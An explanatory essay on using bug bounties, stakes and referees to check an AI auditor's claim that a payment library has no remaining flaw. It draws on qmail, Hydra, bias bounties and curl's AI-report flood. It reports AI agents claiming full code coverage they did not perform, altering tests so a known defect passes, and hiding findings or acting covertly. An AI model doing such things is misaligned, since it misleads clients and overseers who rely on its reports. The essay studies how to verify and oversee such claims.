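# Bug bounties and counterexample rewards as a check on an AI's claim that no flaw remains

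## Absence claims and the parties to a challenge

A bug bounty is money that an organisation pays to outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems. Companies mostly use bounties to learn about flaws they had missed, but bounties can also test a claim that no flaws remain. Suppose a company asks an AI system to audit a payment library, the shared code through which its online shop takes card payments. The AI system reports that no flaw remains that lets a remote user run code on the company's servers. This is an absence claim, a statement that something does not exist in a system. The company has no direct way to confirm it, and a second audit would only produce the same kind of claim from somebody else. But the company can offer a reward to anyone who proves the claim false, and arrange for the AI system, or the firm that operates it, to lose something if anyone succeeds.

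Bug bounties are well established. Google's programmes alone paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers with bounties for AI. Those bounties test the AI system itself, whereas in the payment-library case the AI system makes the claim being tested. The idea of using bounties to back up claims dates back to at least 2020, when Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed them as one way to make AI developers' statements verifiable. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), they also warned that a bounty cannot establish trustworthiness on its own.

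Such a scheme has four parties. The helper is the AI system that did the work and makes the absence claim. The client is the person or organisation that relies on the claim and sets up the scheme. A challenger is a person or AI system, other than the helper, that searches for a counterexample. A counterexample is a concrete flaw within the claim's stated scope, which therefore refutes the claim. The referee is the person, committee or program that decides whether a submitted counterexample is valid.

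### One flaw against any number of failed searches

A challenger can disprove the helper's claim with one request that makes the payment server run a command of the challenger's choosing, however many earlier searches found nothing. The claim may still be false even if a thousand challengers find no such request, because the flaw may be somewhere none of them looked.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated how long it would take to fully test a hardware multiplier at his university that took two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Testers could only sample the pairs, so their tests could reveal bugs but never prove there were none. Programs with more parts are also less likely to be free of bugs. If every part is correct with the same probability, the chance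 that the whole program is correct is roughly that probability raised to the power of the number of parts. A library of 300 functions, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of being entirely correct.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, for security in general, an observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not show that the password was safe.

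There are exceptions. A tester who can try every possible input to a function can prove it correct, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* credits this point to Dijkstra himself. Herley's argument concerns statements with no time limit, so anyone can check on day 91 whether somebody reported a valid flaw within 90 days. Neither exception helps much with the payment library. A remote user can send it far more distinct requests than anybody could try, and the client wants to know whether a flaw exists, not whether somebody reported one by a deadline.

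The asymmetry is useful to the client because checking a flaw can take much less work than finding one. A challenger may need weeks to find a way into the library. Once it is written up, the referee can run the request against a test copy and see whether the command executes.

### Three helpers, one sentence

Dijkstra's solution was to reason about the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A helper that reads source code does this, so in principle its clean report could be stronger evidence than any number of random tests. But the helper is itself a black box to the client, and it can write that no flaw remains whether it was careful, careless or hiding something.

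The careful helper may still be wrong, even though it searched well and found nothing. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three AI models on flaws that their employer, Airbnb, had confirmed and repaired. The models found between 37% and 71% of 49 flaws when asked to audit the code as it stood just before the repair, and between 18% and 52% of 40 flaws when asked to review only the change that had introduced the flaw. In three cases one model, GPT-5.5, opened the file that contained an unsafe call allowing remote code execution and reported nothing. The samples are small and come from one company, and newer models exist, but the payment-library claim is about the same kind of flaw that GPT-5.5 missed.

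A careless helper can search little and still write the same report as a careful one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs that included a security audit of a billing service and a go/no-go check on a payments release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file entirely unread, where reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with about 53% explicitly claiming full coverage and about 28% not mentioning the gap. The billing service's files would together have filled only 3.5% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain the results for that job.

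Two of the billing-service reports show how little basis the client has for judging what a model read. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated that it had read the full source, roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files. It had opened only 41 of the files and caught none of the four defects that the researchers had planted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna described a static review covering authentication, payment flows, export handling and several other areas. It had read every line and caught all four defects. If anything, the false statement sounds more thorough. The unread files mattered, because across all the tasks, models reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Smyth and colleagues built their tasks to demand thorough reading and caution against applying the rates to all AI work, but an audit for remote code execution also demands thorough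 reading.

In 12 of the 40 change reviews at Airbnb, Claude Opus 4.7 was careless enough to return an empty list of findings without opening any file. The software around a model can also be at fault. Evron (2026) points out in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that this software can drop code before the model sees it, and that the resulting empty report usually looks the same as one for clean code.

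A concealing helper finds a flaw and leaves it out of its report. In an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026), AI agents with notes from earlier, harmless jobs altered tests so that a known security defect passed in 33 of 60 episodes, compared with none of 15 without the notes. This did not require an intent to deceive, since most of the altered tests repeated a repair that had been right in the earlier jobs. The effect on the client is the same as that of deliberate deception, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds growing experimental evidence, including models that can tell a test from real use. The evaluation group Apollo Research reports that training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, though rare cases of serious misbehaviour remained. Concealment may well be the rarest of the three cases, but a client who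 has only the clean report cannot rule it out.

### A full round

A round starts with the claim and its scope. The helper states that version 4.2 of the payment library, in its default configuration, contains no flaw that lets a remote user run code. A flaw that only crashes the server is out of scope. The firm that operates the helper deposits a stake, which it forfeits if the claim fails. The client posts a reward and a deadline, say 90 days. For comparison, Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type and severity of flaw, and its reviewers decide the final amount.

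Challengers then decide whether a search is worth the effort. A challenger who finds something submits a report with steps to reproduce it, and the referee rules on whether the effect is real and within scope. Many submissions fail at this point. Wang and colleagues note that most reports at Google do not lead to a bug that a product team has to handle. If the referee rules for the challenger, the client pays the reward and the operator loses some or all of its stake, which is called slashing. If the deadline passes without a valid counterexample, the client keeps the reward money and the operator gets its stake back. The client then also has somewhat less reason to doubt the library, to a degree that depends on how hard anyone searched.

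An ordinary bug bounty rewards people who find flaws, but it doesn't require the helper's side to put up a stake it could lose. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* quotes as its model case a description by HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, of a sequence of scope, report, validation and payment. *EigenAI* (2026) combines a reward with a stake in a system for checking that an operator ran the AI computation it was paid for. When someone disputes a result, a committee repeats the computation and votes, and a successful challenger receives a share of the stake the operator forfeits.

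Six quantities describe a round:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the payment library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | probability that a flaw remains | unknown; the client has to estimate it |
| q | chance that one challenger's search finds the flaw, if there is one | 5% |
| c | cost of one search | $1,000 |
| R | reward for a valid counterexample | the client's choice |
| P | detection probability: the chance that, if a flaw exists, somebody finds it, reports it and wins the ruling | depends on searchers and referee |
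| S | stake behind the claim | fixed before the round opens |

The quantities q and P are easy to confuse. They are equal if exactly one challenger searches, reports any flaw found and gets a correct ruling, in which case an existing flaw survives the round 95 times in 100. Additional independent searches raise P. A challenger who sells the flaw to criminals, or a referee who wrongly rejects it, lowers P without changing q. The remaining doubt is the probability that a flaw exists even though the round produced no valid counterexample.

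### What the client can pull on

Rewards encourage challengers to test the helper's claim. This can expose a flaw behind any of the three reports, including one that a careful helper honestly missed. On their own, the rewards don't give a careless helper a reason to open more files or a concealing helper a reason to speak up, because neither loses anything when a challenger succeeds.

A stake changes that, as long as P is not close to zero. It may become worthwhile for a careless helper to read the remaining files, or to narrow its claim to the files it did read, to avoid the risk of slashing. A concealing helper is more exposed, because the flaw certainly exists and the helper keeps the stake only if the flaw goes undetected. A careful helper has little left to improve, but its operator faces a small risk of losing S over an honest miss and will presumably want a higher fee.

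A deferred penalty is a loss imposed on the helper when a flaw is found after the client has accepted the work. The operator might have to refund its fee after a break-in the following year, or a developer might take back reward that the system earned in training. This can penalize careless and concealing helpers whose flaws no challenger found within the 90 days, as long as there is still an operator to charge or a system to retrain. Like the stake, it also penalizes careful helpers that were unlucky.

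### Paid audits and formal proofs

The client could instead hire human auditors and pay them for each search. At $1,000 a search, $20,000 buys twenty searches whether or not the library has a flaw. A reward is paid only if someone finds a flaw. No contract covers a bounty hunter's time, as Wang and colleagues observe, and pay depends on skill, luck and whether there is a bug to find. A $20,000 reward may therefore draw many searches or none, and the client may never learn how many took place.

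Paid testers may go easy on an employer or on the work of their peers. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding such incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. The closest early trial with AI was OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that it yielded fewer valuable examples than the company's internal testing and independent audits, but mostly blamed the contest's setup. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a larger and better-specified reward would do.

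A formal proof establishes the absence of flaws only relative to a specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. It also relies on assumptions about the machine the program runs on and the attacker it faces. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024), a survey, describes one bug that escaped verification because the specification was incomplete and another that escaped because an axiom was wrong. In the seL4 project, researchers proved that information could flow through the system's storage channels only as its security policy allowed. Five years later the Spectre side channel, a leak in the processor, violated that property. Herley notes that a wrong assumption about what attackers cannot do becomes apparent as soon as somebody observes a successful attack. A client with a proof for the payment library could therefore still sensibly offer a reward for a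 counterexample, and a valid one would reveal a gap in the specification, a false assumption or an error in the proof.

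## What counts as a counterexample and who decides

A challenger who reports a flaw in the payment library gets the reward only if the flaw refutes the helper's claim. To do so, the flaw must fall within the claim's stated scope, so a request that merely crashes the server does not qualify. The referee must be able to reproduce the flaw from the challenger's instructions. It must also be exploitable under the claim's assumptions, such as the default configuration and an attacker who starts with no access to the server.

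A report can meet one condition and fail another. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, and supplied reproducers (scripts or inputs that trigger the problem). According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* by Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, the maintainers upheld five of the reports, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and judged three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, since its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the rejected reports described real defects that fell outside the scope. The maintainers had been raising their requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

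Disputes over assumptions can be harder to settle, because people who make a claim may not write its assumptions down until somebody breaks one.

### The qmail guarantee

In March 1997 the programmer Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current release of his mail server, qmail. *The qmail security guarantee* gives the example of a user exploiting qmail to take over another account. Bernstein excluded problems outside qmail, such as bugs in the operating system, in network protocols and in scripts that users run from their mail-forwarding files. He also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which make a server unavailable, because every mail server is open to them and a fix would mean overhauling several major protocols. A group of qmail users offered another $1,000 for one year under similar rules, and nobody claimed it.

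In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski published three flaws in how qmail handles very large amounts of data on 64-bit machines, and claimed that they allowed a remote exploit of qmail-smtpd, the program that receives incoming mail. The code assumes that the length of any array in memory fits in a 32-bit number, which is at most about 4.3 billion. Bernstein denied that the flaws allowed an exploit, replying that nobody gives a qmail-smtpd process gigabytes of memory.

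Fifteen years later, the security firm Qualys came across the same flaws during an audit. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) supports Bernstein on qmail-smtpd, since every package the firm examined limited that program's memory, to roughly 7 MB on the Linux system Debian 10. But the faulty code also runs in qmail-local, which delivers mail to users on the machine, and none of the packages limited its memory.

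Qualys sent a message with one header line of nearly 4 GB. qmail-local enlarges its buffer by an eighth each time it fills, and at this length the new size exceeded the 32-bit maximum and wrapped round to a much smaller one. The program then reserved about 512 MB and copied nearly 4 GB into it. Qualys could control what the surplus overwrote, and so run any command as any user except the administrator and a few system accounts. The attack needed 8 GB of memory and 4 GB of disk space and worked on Debian's package in its default configuration.

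Bernstein did not pay the bounty. He told Qualys that his page had mentioned the 32-bit assumption for many years, and that he runs every qmail service under a memory limit (about 12 MB) and recommends the same to others. Guninski asked on a public mailing list whether any money had been paid. Qualys replied in *Re: Remote Code Execution in qmail* (2020) that Bernstein considered the flaw a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts, and that the bounty would in any case belong to Guninski.

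Bernstein's defence has some merit. His terms excluded faults outside qmail from the start, and the attack fails under the limit he uses himself. On Debian, the attack also relied on a bug in a third-party patch that should have rejected Qualys's oddly formed recipient address. That bug helps his case less than it seems to, because unpatched qmail accepts the address anyway.

The case against Bernstein rests on what he had told users. The security researcher who writes as Solar Designer tried not to take sides. In *Re: Short notes on qmail security guarantee* (2020), he searched the qmail source tree for the word "limit" and found no mention that safe use requires a memory limit. The only statement he could find was Bernstein's denial on the guarantee page, which Bernstein had apparently added after Guninski's report and which covers only qmail-smtpd. The qmail home page advertised that only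 memory limited the length of a header line. Michal Zalewski (2020), another security researcher, was blunter in the same thread. He argued that developers may rely on an unusual constraint, but their program must then impose it or check for it at run time, and that a cautionary footnote in the documentation is not enough.

On the 1997 terms, the challengers seem to have the better case. They ran commands as other users on a system set up the way Debian ships it, and this comes close to Bernstein's own example of a security hole. The dispute was over an assumption that Bernstein had apparently published only after the first report, not over whether the exploit worked. Bernstein also ruled on the dispute himself, and his page still carries the claim that nobody has found any security holes in qmail. A claimant who writes the scope and judges the disputes can keep a claim formally unrefuted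 indefinitely, even in good faith. Bernstein may simply have thought the assumption too obvious to mention.

The firm operating the payment-library helper would have a stronger motive to rule this way, because it loses its stake if a report succeeds. The client can prevent much of this trouble by publishing a complete machine image before the round opens, including the library, the operating system, the startup scripts and every memory limit. Any request that runs a command on that machine then counts, whichever component is at fault. Under this rule, Qualys would have won if the image had been Debian's default and lost if it had been Bernstein's own setup, and everybody would have known in advance which one applied. However, the client may have to pay for flaws in an operating system that the helper never reviewed. It therefore makes sense to rule separately on whether the challenger gets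 the reward and whether the operator loses its stake.

### A program that runs the exploit

Once the machine's configuration is set, a program can act as referee. It starts a fresh copy of the machine, sends it the challenger's request and checks whether a command has run, for example by looking for a file that only such a command could have created. Every challenger faces the same test, and neither the client nor the operator can dispute the result.

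A program like this can reject fabricated reports with almost no effort. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one such report from the earlier wave of AI submissions to curl. The function said to contain the flaw did not exist, the debugger session was made up and the crash did not happen. A maintainer has to read such a report closely to see this, but the program only has to run what the challenger supplied and detect that nothing happens.

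The program will, however, reject a real flaw if its finder has not built a working attack. Guninski's 2005 report would probably have failed this test, since nobody published an attack that worked on a default installation for another fifteen years. The problem is smaller now, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *ignore the slop* that producing a reproducer, once a complicated part of a researcher's work, takes a prompt or two. Challengers also need a system they are allowed to attack. GitGuardian once reported leaked private keys to bounty programs, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. A published test machine removes that obstacle for the payment library.

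### Disagreement between independent versions

Somebody has to specify what harm looks like for the exploit-running program. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) avoid this requirement for smart contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Under their scheme, Hydra, developers independently write several versions of the same contract, preferably in different programming languages, and a controlling contract passes each request to every version. If all the outputs match, it returns the result. If they differ, at least one version must be wrong, so the controlling contract undoes any changes, pays a reward to whoever sent the request and switches to a mode for returning the funds to their owners. The disagreement itself is the counterexample, and payment is automatic. This also removes a standoff that Breidenbach and colleagues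 describe in ordinary bounties, where the payer wants to see the exploit before paying and the finder fears revealing it and getting nothing.

Hydra can also make a modest reward compete with a large theft. Suppose an attacker has found a bug in one of three versions. She can claim the reward R now, or keep quiet and look for an attack that fools all three versions in the same way and lets her take the contract's whole balance. While she looks, honest challengers are searching too, and her bug becomes worthless as soon as one of them claims the reward. Let G be the ratio between the chance that an input breaks at least one version and the chance that it breaks all of them. If the honest challengers together search as fast as she does, they find a bug in some version G times as often as she finds a full attack. She therefore wins the race with probability 1/(G + 1), and claiming now is the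 better choice if

R > balance / (G + 1).

Breidenbach and colleagues used data from a NASA experiment with independently developed programs to calculate an average G of 4,400 for three versions. At that value, a reward of about $2,300 would be enough to protect a contract holding $10 million. However, an attacker who already has a full attack has no reason to report it unless the reward exceeds the contract's balance.

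The calculation fails if an attacker loses nothing by waiting. On a blockchain, an attacker who keeps a bug secret can wait until someone else submits a claim, then get her own in ahead of it. To prevent this, Breidenbach and colleagues have challengers commit to a claim through what looks like an ordinary transfer to a new address, and reveal it only later. To be sure of having an earlier claim, an attacker must then keep making commitments, each of which costs her a deposit. For a $100,000 reward, one week of competition and about 25 minutes to reveal a commitment, a deposit of $278 is enough to make this unprofitable.

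If all the versions share a flaw, they give the same wrong answer, and Hydra detects nothing and pays no bounty. Breidenbach and colleagues reviewed nine well-known smart-contract failures and judged that independent versions would probably have prevented six. Hydra would have only partially addressed two others, which were the two largest, at $300 million and $180 million. Smart contracts also suit the scheme unusually well, because they are short and their owners would usually rather halt them than lose the money. For the payment library, the client would have to commission at least one more library, run every payment through each version and stop taking payments whenever they disagreed. A hijacked version could also run the attacker's command before the outputs are compared, so each version would need its own sealed-off environment.

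### Certificates of bias

An automatic check can also handle claims about averages, which no single input can settle. For example, a developer might claim that no group of people gets noticeably worse predictions from its AI model than necessary. In Twitter's 2021 bounty on bias in its image-cropping algorithm, human judges assessed written submissions. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) replaces the judges with a calculation.

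The challenger submits a rule that picks out a group, together with an alternative model that makes fewer errors on that group than the developer's model. The alternative model is needed because some groups, such as photographs of partly hidden faces, are hard for any model, and poor results on them do not show that the developer could have done better. A program can check the pair on data withheld from the challengers. It multiplies the group's share of all cases by the drop in the group's error rate. If the group makes up 20% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 25%, the improvement is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. When the program accepts a pair, the alternative model is used for that group, and the overall error rate falls by the same amount. A further mechanism keeps later updates from noticeably raising the error rate of groups that earlier challengers helped.

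The convergence result follows from this bookkeeping. If the program accepts only pairs that lower the overall error by at least ε, there can be at most (starting error)/ε updates, because the error cannot fall below zero. With a starting error of 20% and ε = 0.01, there can be at most 20 updates. After the last update, either the model is within ε of the best that any model could achieve with the available information, or it isn't and none of the participants can show it. The developer cannot tell from the theorem which of the two is true. Globus-Harris and colleagues consider this the best anyone can hope for, because in general no practical amount of data and computation could refute a claim that a model is optimal.

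The guarantee applies only to the population from which the developer drew its data. If the developer collected too few representative examples of a group, or didn't record the facts needed to predict its outcomes well, no certificate will reveal the problem. The choice of data is an assumption of the claim, like qmail's memory limit, and here too the claimant usually makes it.

Precision also requires a lot of data. With a finite sample, the program can guarantee only that pairs it rejects were worth less than ε and pairs it accepts at least ε/2, which doubles the maximum number of updates. The held-back data the theorem requires grows slowly with the number of submissions but with the cube of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, a million submissions and a 5% chance of any error, the formula gives about 1.1 billion examples. That is a worst-case figure, and the paper mentions techniques that would reduce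 it about tenfold. A developer with a few million examples would still need a much larger ε to get the formal guarantee.

The payment library has no similar convergence result. Repairing a flaw there does not lower a quantity with a known minimum, and the repair may introduce a new flaw, so any number of valid reports could follow.

### Human judgment

People can judge questions that nobody specified in advance, such as whether an unforeseen effect matters or an unstated assumption was reasonable. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security team investigates each report, accepts or rejects it, and explains its rejections. But Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer. In his weekly message of October 24, 2026, he describes receiving about 10 new reports a day and spending most of the week sorting them out.

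Human referees may also have their own interests, as the qmail case shows. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* reports the same concern about companies that run their own bias bounties, and a call for the affected community to own the bounties instead.

Publishing the rulings helps because outsiders can then see what the referee rejected and why. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked researchers to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can comment on the assessment. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell into these categories. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the maintainers made the change to cope with the workload, but it also exposes their judgments to criticism. Reports of high or critical severity stay private. These would presumably include a flaw that lets a remote user run code on a payment server, since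 publishing it before the repair would help attackers. For such a flaw, the client and the operator would need an outside referee whom both accept and neither can bribe.

### Invalid reports

A public reward also attracts reports from people who have found nothing but hope that some will pay out, and AI has made such reports easy to write. curl paid bounties from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. Stenberg's announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), describes ending them as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also left HackerOne, its reporting platform, but soon regretted leaving. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that it would return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

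The fabricated reports then almost disappeared, but the workload remained. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that the maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. Almost all the reports involved AI. It is unclear whether removing the money got rid of the junk reports, because the project also changed platforms twice in the same weeks and AI tools were improving quickly.

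Stenberg writes that the bad reports to curl have gone, but Google was still receiving many invalid ones. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The difference may be partly because Google was still offering money and curl was not. The two may also be counting different things. Stenberg means invented findings, whereas Google's invalid reports could include genuine bugs that don't affect security, like most of the 45 from Anthropic's scanner.

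GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but complained in *Raising the bar*, a post from May 2026, of reports without a working demonstration, attack scenarios that do not hold up under scrutiny, and findings already on its published list of ineligible issues. It now requires a working demonstration and applies its scope more strictly. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, GitHub also said that users are responsible for some risks, such as copying a malicious project to their own machines. Bernstein drew a similar boundary around qmail, but GitHub published its boundary as a general rule. In July the company split the programme into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

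### Deposits and other entry costs

Another approach is to limit reports or require a deposit. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists rules of this kind that bounty platforms have introduced. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns money. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission, keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, and returns it if the researcher made an honest mistake.

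A deposit has to be large enough to discourage worthless reports. If the reward is $20,000 and a worthless report has a 1% chance of getting past the referee, sending one is worth $200 on average, so a $50 deposit would hardly discourage anyone. The sender would lose the deposit 99 times in 100 and would break even if it were about $202. An honest challenger with an 80% chance of success would forfeit about $40 of that deposit on average, even without refunds for good faith, which is little compared with the $1,000 cost of a search. If the claimant is the referee, an honest challenger's odds are much worse, and a deposit would mainly punish people for disagreeing with the claimant.

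Oyama and colleagues built a model to find out when entry costs of all kinds benefit the company that offers the reward. The company posts a reward, and researchers join if their expected earnings cover the cost of entry. Researchers who join compete with criminals to find the same severe flaws first. The criminals pay no entry cost, because they never submit a report. Raising the cost therefore drives away some researchers and lets criminals find more of the flaws first, which increases the expected damage. It also reduces the number of reports and so what the company spends on reviewing them.

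Whether a higher entry cost helps the company depends on its review burden, the cost of processing the reports that one unit of search effort generates. In the main example, a higher entry cost shrinks the pool from about 26 researchers to 9. This raises the company's total costs from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units if reviewing is free, but lowers them from 16.8 to 15.7 at a review burden of 0.4. The entry cost helps the company when the review burden is above a threshold of about 0.211 and hurts it below that. The threshold rises with the damage from a breach, from 0.118 when a breach costs 10 units to 0.211 when it costs 30.

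These results hold for a company that leaves its reward unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its reward never gains from the entry cost, because it could have reduced the number of researchers more cheaply by offering a smaller reward. A platform could easily miss the harm. The researchers who remain have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the group finds less.

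Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and the threshold of 0.211 does not correspond to any dollar amount. More seriously, the model leaves out worthless reports, which the rules were meant to deter, so it probably understates the rules' benefit. It also assumes that researchers and criminals look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite measurements by the research organisation RAND in which the two sides' discoveries overlapped by less than 1% over 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years. In a 90-day round on the payment library, criminals would therefore rarely find the flaw that a deterred challenger would have reported. The client would still learn less from the round, because fewer searchers mean a lower P.

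Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if it saved more on reviews and rewards than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it deterred. If a breach through the payment library would cost $1 million, a deposit that deters one such report passes only if it saves more than $1 million. A rule that fails the test may still have been worthwhile, because criminals will not find every flaw that goes unreported.

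They would prefer a filter that removes worthless reports without deterring anyone, but concede that precise filters are hard to build. One would be easier to build for the payment library, because the library's claim concerns a single effect that a program can observe. The client could let anyone submit a request to the exploit-running program for free, and charge a deposit only to challengers who want a human to overturn the result.

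## What an unclaimed reward shows

Suppose the 90 days run out and nobody has produced a request that makes the payment server run a command. How much this should reassure the client depends on how likely the same result would have been if the library had a flaw.

### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Before the round, the client puts the probability of a flaw at m. The round can then end without a valid counterexample in two ways. Either the library has no flaw, which has probability 1 − m, or it has one and the round misses it, which has probability m(1 − P). The two add up to 1 − mP. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the remaining doubt equal to the second case's share of that total:

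remaining doubt = m(1 − P) / (1 − mP).

The formula assumes that the referee never upholds a false counterexample against a sound library. Using a program that runs the exploit on a test machine as the referee nearly guarantees this.

Suppose 1,000 libraries each go through a bounty round, with m = 20%, so 200 have a flaw and 800 don't. If P = 90%, the rounds expose 180 of the flawed libraries. The rewards for the other 820 go unclaimed, and 20 of those libraries are flawed, so the remaining doubt is 2.4%. If P = 37%, the rounds expose only 74, and 126 of the 926 libraries with unclaimed rewards are flawed, or 13.6%. If P = 0, all 1,000 rewards go unclaimed and the doubt stays at 20%.

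If each search has a 5% chance of finding an existing flaw (q = 5%), nine independent searches have a 37% chance of detecting it, provided that finders report and the referee rules correctly. Reaching 90% takes 45 searches. Nine honest searches that find nothing therefore remove only about a third of the client's doubt, at a total cost of $9,000.

If P is the chance that someone would claim the reward if a flaw existed, an unclaimed reward multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − P. A client who starts with a 20% chance of a flaw has odds of 1 to 4, and an unclaimed round with P = 90% lowers them to 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. A client who starts at 50%, perhaps because this helper has skipped files before, is still left with a 9.1% chance of a flaw after the same round. Getting from 20% to 1% requires a P of about 96%.

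### Found, reported and upheld

P is the product of the chances of a find, a report and a favourable ruling, each conditional on the step before. The figures below are invented, with m = 20% throughout:

| Weak point | Found | Reported | Upheld | P | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 95% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 2.4% |
| few capable searchers | 10% | 98% | 97% | 10% | 18.4% |
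| finders keep quiet | 95% | 10% | 97% | 9% | 18.5% |
| referee rejects valid reports | 95% | 98% | 10% | 9% | 18.5% |

P can never exceed its smallest factor. If the referee rejects nine valid reports in ten, P can be no higher than 10% even if challengers are certain to find the flaw, so a reward that attracts hundreds more of them achieves almost nothing. This may have happened with the qmail guarantee, which still looks unbroken because Bernstein rejected Guninski's report.

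A client who knows that P is low can give the silence less weight, but one who overestimates P will be too confident that no flaw remains. For example, a client who uses the first row when the third applies will put the chance that a flaw remains at 2.4% instead of 18.5%. The overall P can also be too high for the flaws that matter most, because finders have the most reason to keep quiet about flaws that a thief would pay the most for. A client can measure part of P by planting flaws and counting how many are reported, but can't measure it from the silence alone.

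### A lower bound in dollars

A reward can also support a claim about money, which requires no estimate of m or P. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. He argued that a developer can put a lower bound on this cost with a standing reward. The argument has four premises:

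1. The developer pays a fixed reward for every distinct flaw and repairs each one, until the reports cease.
2. Anyone who believes they can find a flaw for less than the reward will do so.
3. A finder earns more by reporting the flaw than by selling it to a criminal who offers less.
4. The developer has repaired every flaw it knows about.

If all four conditions hold, the developer can claim that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter considers one loophole, in which a finder sells the flaw cheaply to several buyers. He replies that any of those buyers could profit by reporting it for the full reward, as long as the developer accepts anonymous reports.

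An unclaimed reward supports a weaker conclusion than the helper's claim that no flaw remains. If the payment library has a flaw and each $1,000 search has an independent 5% chance of finding it, a thief needs 20 searches on average, so the cost to break is about $20,000 plus the cost of building the attack. A $15,000 reward could go unclaimed and Schechter's bound would be correct even though the library has a flaw.

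Whether a bound of that size is enough depends on how much a thief can gain. Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A thief could do that with a flaw in a payment library that many shops share.

A claimed reward supports a firmer conclusion than an unclaimed one. If a tester sells a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it at the same price, so the system cost no more than $5,000 to break before the repair. One sale establishes this upper bound, whereas inferring a lower bound from an unclaimed reward requires the premises to hold for everybody who might have found a flaw.

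### Schneier's objections

Four years earlier the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) had attacked this kind of inference in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. Companies were offering prizes to anyone who could break their products and treating the lack of a winner as proof of security. Schneier thought it proved only that nobody had won, and gave three reasons.

Schneier's first complaint was that the terms of such contests are usually unfair. The designers of FEAL, a 1980s cipher, published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won it, although cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other methods and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed. This objection challenges Schechter's premise that the developer pays for every flaw, since the FEAL prize didn't cover the flaws that people found and published. Better terms can fix this. For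 his own cipher, Twofish, Schneier offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis from outside the design team, whether or not it broke the cipher.

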